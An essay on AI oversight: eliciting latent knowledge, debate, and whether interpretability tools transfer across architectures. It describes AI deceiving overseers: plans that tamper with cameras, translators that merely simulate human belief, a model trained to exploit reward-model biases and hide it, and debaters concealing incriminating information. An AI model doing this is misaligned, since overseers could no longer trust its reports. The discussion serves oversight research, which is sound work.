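An action's consequences are the most direct evidence of whether it was a good one, but they may come too late. They do for a transit system, and a robot can do irreversible damage in a second. If the agent has an accurate model of the world, the judge could look at its predictions before it acts, and developers could search for the plan whose predicted results look best.

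But a plan can look good because it changes what the judge will see. A person who watches the world through cameras and sensors will approve of any plan that produces the right readings, including one that tampers with the cameras. More sensors make tampering harder, but a capable system may be able to falsify all their readings. The agent's internal prediction might include the tampering, in which case the judge would want to ask what the agent predicts rather than about the pictures.

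### What a translator learns to report

A separate model, or a separate part of the same model, could translate a system's internal states into words. The researchers who measured the legibility tax suggested this to avoid it. The system would reason in whatever way works best, and the translator would turn the result into an argument that people can check.

Kim and Lee built such a translator for written mathematics. They first trained a solver for accuracy alone, then trained a second model to rewrite its solutions for a weak verifier while keeping the final answer. The rewriting lost almost no accuracy: the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained to be both correct and checkable. But they didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check, and they acknowledge that the single model may have done badly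 partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof.

*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) describes a model that takes images and text as input and reasons in vectors. Training rewards the model for giving the right answer and for decoding its vectors into readable steps. According to the paper, people can't supervise the vectors directly because nobody knows what correct ones look like.

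Like written steps, the decoded ones may be an explanation the model made up afterwards. Kim and Lee call their translator faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, so a translator that invented an entirely new argument for the same answer would pass this test. An invented argument is acceptable for a mathematical proof, and also for debate, where the judge checks the argument and not its origin.

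An invented argument is not enough when overseers need to learn what the system knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a plan that looks good because it tampers with the cameras. The model that predicts the camera images "knows" about the tampering, in the sense that it needs this information to predict them. The problem is how to train the model, or a translator attached to it, to report what it knows.

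Suppose a system manages the platforms of a train station and predicts what the station's cameras will show. Developers train a translator to answer "Is the platform crowded?", using cases people labelled after watching the footage. Two different translators could do well in this training. One reads the system's internal states and reports whether the platform is crowded. The other works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* calls this second translator a human simulator.

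| Situation | Platform | Footage | Translator that reports what the system knows | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late evening | Empty | Empty | "Not crowded" | "Not crowded" |
| Rush hour | Crowded | Crowded | "Crowded" | "Crowded" |
| Camera replays old footage in rush hour | Crowded | Empty | "Crowded" | "Not crowded" |

As long as the training cases are like the first two, both translators give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ only when someone has tampered with the camera, which is when the developers most need the truth. Adding such cases to the training data helps only if people notice the tampering. People who miss it will label the platform as empty, and training will favour the human simulator.

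More or better labels may not solve this, because there can always be cases that the labellers misjudge. Training may produce whichever translator is easier to learn. Pretraining on human writing makes people's answers easier to predict, which favours the human simulator. For a successor without this pretraining, the human simulator might be harder to learn, but so might the other translator, because the successor's concepts could be further from ours.

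One strategy discussed by the Alignment Research Center is to look for signs that the translator is a human simulator. A human simulator has to do much of the reasoning that a person would do, so its internal states should help predict human behaviour. Developers could train another model to predict human behaviour from the translator's internal states, and penalise the translator if the predictions are accurate. But an honest translator also needs some information about people, at least what they mean by "crowded". The test would have to distinguish this information from a full simulation of what people believe.

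The problem is easier if people only want answers to simple questions, such as whether a platform is crowded, and not to questions such as whether a transit plan is fair to poorer districts. In the talk that Gerlach announced, Christiano argued that eliciting knowledge would achieve much of what safe deployment requires, even if it worked only where there is little doubt about what the model knows or how to describe it to a person.

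Debate can help if the tampering leaves a trace. If Alice says the platform is empty, Bob could point out that the same woman with a red suitcase walks past at 8:05 and again at 8:35, and the judge could check both moments in the footage. Training would reward Bob for using information held in the system. If no record contains a trace, the judge has only the two translators' claims to judge by, and will probably believe the one who agrees with the footage. Training on those verdicts would teach both translators to say what the judge already believes.

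## Whether oversight protocols or interpretability would better survive a change of architecture

Debate and amplification train a model using its answers and arguments, without anyone having to look inside it. Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal computations represent and do, so its tools have to fit the model's parts. The usual view is therefore that the protocols would survive a change of architecture, but researchers would have to rebuild most of their interpretability tools.

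An oversight protocol can follow the same procedure on a new architecture, but it will work only if the network can argue in terms that people understand. Whether interpretability methods carry over is easier to test, because several kinds of network can now do the same job.

### Tools that moved to recurrent networks

A Transformer processes all the earlier text whenever it writes a token, so its total computation grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent network keeps a state of fixed size and updates it after each token. Mamba and RWKV are recurrent designs that roughly match Transformers of the same size at predicting text. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests three tools developed for Transformers on these two designs.

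One interpretability tool steers a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. To compute the vector, researchers take many questions, such as whether the model agrees to be changed so that it uses more slang, and average the difference between its activations when the prompt ends in "yes" and when it ends in "no". In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 15 percentage points, compared with 20 in a similar-sized Transformer trained on the same text. Steering hardly affected some behaviours in either model, such as telling users what they want to hear.

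Another tool, the tuned lens, turns the unfinished computation at each layer into a prediction of the next token. These predictions improved from layer to layer on the recurrent networks, as on Transformers. A similar method had worked earlier on image classifiers. The tool needs each layer to add its result to a running total, as layers in both recurrent networks and Transformers do, but it doesn't depend on how a network looks back at earlier text. A later architecture without this running total would be a harder test than Mamba.

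The third test is the most relevant to oversight. Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly when the name Bob appeared in the prompt and correctly when Alice did. They trained linear probes on the models' activations for easy questions with Alice, then used the probes to find the right answers to hard questions with Bob. They measured how often a probe scored a random true example above a random false one, which would be 50% by guessing. The simplest probe reached 78% on Mamba and 75% on the Transformer, and all six methods scored higher on Mamba. However, on two of the eleven tasks, the probes averaged about 50% on both networks.

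### The same features in different parts

These tools treat a layer's activations as a whole. Other interpretability research identifies individual features and the circuits that connect them, and these might depend more on the architecture. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared a small Mamba model with Pythia-160M, a Transformer of about the same size.

They used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature might respond to digits or to a particular word ending. They ran both models on a million tokens of text and, for each Pythia feature, looked for the Mamba feature that was active on the same tokens.

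| What Wang and colleagues compared with Pythia's features | Average correlation of the best match |
|---|---|
| A second dictionary for the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia model, trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| The Mamba model | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average match by only 0.02 more than retraining the same architecture did. When Wang and colleagues compared individual neurons instead of features, they found almost no similarity. So much of a catalogue of features could still apply after the change, though a catalogue of neurons would be useless.

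The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token. Overseers would probably care most about more complex features, such as one for deception, but these typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Complex features also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so this weakness isn't specific to Mamba.

Wang and colleagues also traced the circuit Mamba uses to complete a repeated name. If a text mentions Ada Novak and later says "Ada" again, a language model tends to predict "Novak". In Transformers, this prediction comes mostly from two attention heads working together. Mamba has no attention heads, so the researchers replaced parts of its computation with the same parts from its computation on an altered text, and checked which replacements spoiled the prediction. Layer 17 stores the pair of names in its state and retrieves it when the first name returns.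 The algorithm is essentially the same as in Transformers, but Mamba stores the pair one token later than necessary, for reasons the researchers don't know. Somebody who knew the Transformer circuit would have known which algorithm to look for in Mamba, but would still have had to find which parts of the model carry it out.

Both models learned to predict text from the same collection, so the similarity could come from the data and the task. In that case, we could infer little from it about a system that designed molecules and learned from laboratory experiments. The evidence therefore suggests that interpretability tools can transfer between language models, which is a much smaller change than most of those discussed so far.

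### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a better test case for systems without language, because it learned chess without seeing a human game. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside it for ideas that strong players didn't already have, and tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters.

Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and chooses one. Schut and colleagues compared the network's activations along the chosen continuation with those along worse ones. They looked for a direction in which the chosen continuation scored higher at every step, using as few activations as possible. For instance, if only the second of three activations were consistently higher in the chosen continuation, the direction would be (0, 1, 0). Each such direction may represent the idea behind the plan.

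Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them.

1. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
2. They then kept only concepts that they could describe better using the patterns in AlphaZero's own games than those in human games. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

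Each grandmaster first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to the puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

One concept involved provoking a weakness before carrying out a plan. AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to make the opponent push a pawn, then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The pushed pawn left the opponent's king more exposed, which later made a queen sacrifice worthwhile. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to two of four.

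Together the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 52 afterwards. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. A solution counted as right only if it matched AlphaZero's move. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move on a concept before the teaching but missed it afterwards, apparently because the plan neglected material and king safety.

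The researchers taught each concept with example positions, so they never had to put it into words. Teaching a judge unfamiliar ideas this way could help meet the requirement that a model and its judge share concepts, and could make debates that depend on those ideas easier to judge. But these pupils were among the best chess players in the world, and chess has a clear winner. For a transit plan or a new molecule, it would be much harder to tell whether the judge had learned a good idea or one of the system's mistakes.

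The method also depends on AlphaZero's search, which records the rejected continuations that researchers compare with the chosen plan. If the successors to language models planned by search, the method might suit them better than it suits language models.

### A lens made of words

The Jacobian lens, one of the most promising recent tools for language models, depends much more on language. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses it to study Anthropic's Claude models. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, on average over a thousand texts. Applied to an activation, it gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say, even if it never says them.

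When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these directions, the model could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. The lens also revealed a hidden aim in one model, which had learned to exploit biases in the reward models used to train it and to conceal this. At the start of its answers, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions, such as what 17 times 23 is. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim.

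A system that outputs motor commands has no vocabulary from which to build such a lens. Researchers could calculate how each activation affects future movements, but they would learn little about the system's aims from, for instance, a tendency to raise the left arm. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that language models may reason in a form close to words because words are all they can produce. If so, a system with other outputs would reason in other forms. Gurnee and colleagues predict, for example, that language models able to generate images could develop a visual component.

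They don't think the lens is enough to monitor even today's models. Well-practised computations bypass these word-like representations, and a harmful habit might too if training had reinforced it enough. The lens can also miss an idea that has no single-token name, and it lists ideas without showing how the model combines them.

Another of their experiments suggests that the protocols may depend on word-like reasoning too. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted its work and asked for one. Its dishonesty score on a set of tasks then fell from 0.25 to 0.07 even without an interruption, and rose back to 0.22 when they removed the associated word directions. Training what the model would say had changed how it behaved when it said nothing about ethics. Debate also trains what a model says, so part of its effect on a language model's behaviour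 might come from the same link between speech and behaviour. If a successor learned to argue in words but planned in some other form, debate might make its arguments more honest without changing how it plans.

### Letting debaters read each other's activations

The two approaches could also make up for each other's weaknesses. A judge's verdict depends on what a system says or does, so two systems with the same outputs receive the same reward, whatever led to them. If the model with the hidden aim answers that 17 times 23 is 391, a judge can only mark it right, but the lens shows a difference between this model and an ordinary one.

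But people can know what a model represents without knowing what it should do. A probe might show that a planner distinguishes rich districts from poor ones, and people would still have to decide which plan is fair. Training also needs a reward, which the protocols supply and an interpretability tool by itself does not.

Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 to show each debater the other's activations, which would combine debate with interpretability. People might find them meaningless, but both debaters run on the same network, and a debater would win more often if it learned to read its opponent's activations. The proposal doesn't depend on a particular architecture, because the debaters would learn to read whatever internal states the network has, so it might outlast tools that researchers design by hand.

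Suppose Alice hides that she chose a bus route to favour a contractor. Bob might find the contractor represented in her activations, but the judge can't read them and would have to take Bob's word for it. Bob would do better to use the finding as a clue and show the judge a cheaper route that avoids the contractor. Researchers could also give the judge readings from their own probe, which neither debater controls, much as software checked the quotations in debates about stories. But the probes on Mamba were wrong so often that the judge should treat a reading as a reason to look further.

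Training might teach Alice to hide incriminating information in a form that Bob can't read, just as grading a model's chain of thought might teach it to hide incriminating reasoning. Bob would also be learning and might keep up, but that isn't guaranteed. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping some interpretability tools out of training and using them only to audit the finished model.

### How researchers prepare for a new paradigm

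Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan assumes that the current way of building frontier AI will continue. On that assumption, developing tools for today's models makes sense even if the tools would not work on a different architecture.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the opposite. He thinks the most powerful systems will combine planning and rewards with something like the learning algorithm of the human cortex, and will not be language models. He doesn't expect such a system to become kind or obedient by itself. He points out that if MuZero's reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never start trying to help anyone. He therefore wants researchers to learn how to design a system's basic drives before anyone works out the learning algorithm, and he studies the parts of the brain that he thinks provide those drives in people.

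His priority differs from both approaches compared here. Debate and amplification produce a reward, so they could perhaps shape part of such a system's motivation, but only if people could judge its behaviour early enough. Probes might also help if the system's model of the world contained concepts that people could find. With either approach, people would still have to decide what the reward should be before the system could understand an argument.

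Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that alignment proposals depend only weakly on architecture. In December 2022, he defended AI-assisted supervision in a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture. Alfour imagined a supervisor that can judge plans up to a day ahead. The system it supervises learns to plan years ahead, and the supervisor approves a plan whose harm it can't foresee. Christiano asked why the supervisor would not improve as well. In his proposal, the planner and the supervisor are parts of one model and learn from the same data, so whatever helps one look further ahead should also help the other.

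This is a good reason to build the helpers from the new system after a change of architecture, instead of keeping an old language model as the judge. But Christiano's reply assumes that the planner's knowledge reaches the supervisor's answers, and he said his own research concerns cases where it does not.

Alfour was also pessimistic about interpretability. He expected that systems would change how they store information once they could use outside tools, such as notes on the internet, and that researchers who looked only inside the network would miss the change. Christiano agreed in principle that a model with even a simple notepad could end up working against people without representing that fact anywhere in its network. He was more optimistic about finding such problems early, because if a method requires people to understand a model's internals, researchers can test their understanding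 on models that are not yet dangerous. He recommended methods that have no particular reason to fail just when failure becomes catastrophic.

### What a second approach is worth

If the protocols might fail after a change of architecture, interpretability is a hedge, and its value depends on how often it would work when they do not. The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the architecture changes, and that the protocols would then have a 50% chance of still working. Assume too that either approach would be enough by itself. Then

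gain from interpretability = chance of a change × chance that interpretability works and the protocols fail.

If interpretability has a 30% chance of surviving the change, and the two approaches fail independently, the gain is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 6 percentage points. If interpretability works only when the protocols also work, the gain is zero.

| Chance that interpretability survives the change | Gain if failures are independent | Gain if failures overlap as much as possible |
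|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 points | 0 points |
| 60% | 12 points | 4 points |

Doubling interpretability's chance of survival from 30% to 60% doubles the gain from adding it if the two approaches fail independently. But if their failures overlap as much as possible, the gain at 60% is smaller than the gain at 30% with independent failures. Overlap helps a combination that needs both approaches to work, such as shared activations. If interpretability has a 30% chance of surviving, both approaches would survive 15% of architecture changes with independent failures and 30% with as much overlap as possible.

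Whether both approaches would fail together depends on what changes. If the new system shared no concepts with people, judges couldn't follow its arguments and probes would find little that people recognised, so both approaches would probably fail. If it shared concepts with people but couldn't express them in words, debate might fail while probes still worked. AlphaZero would be a reasonable system on which to test this. Researchers have already extracted concepts from it, and they could test whether two copies, arguing with moves and example positions, can lead a weaker player to the better plan.
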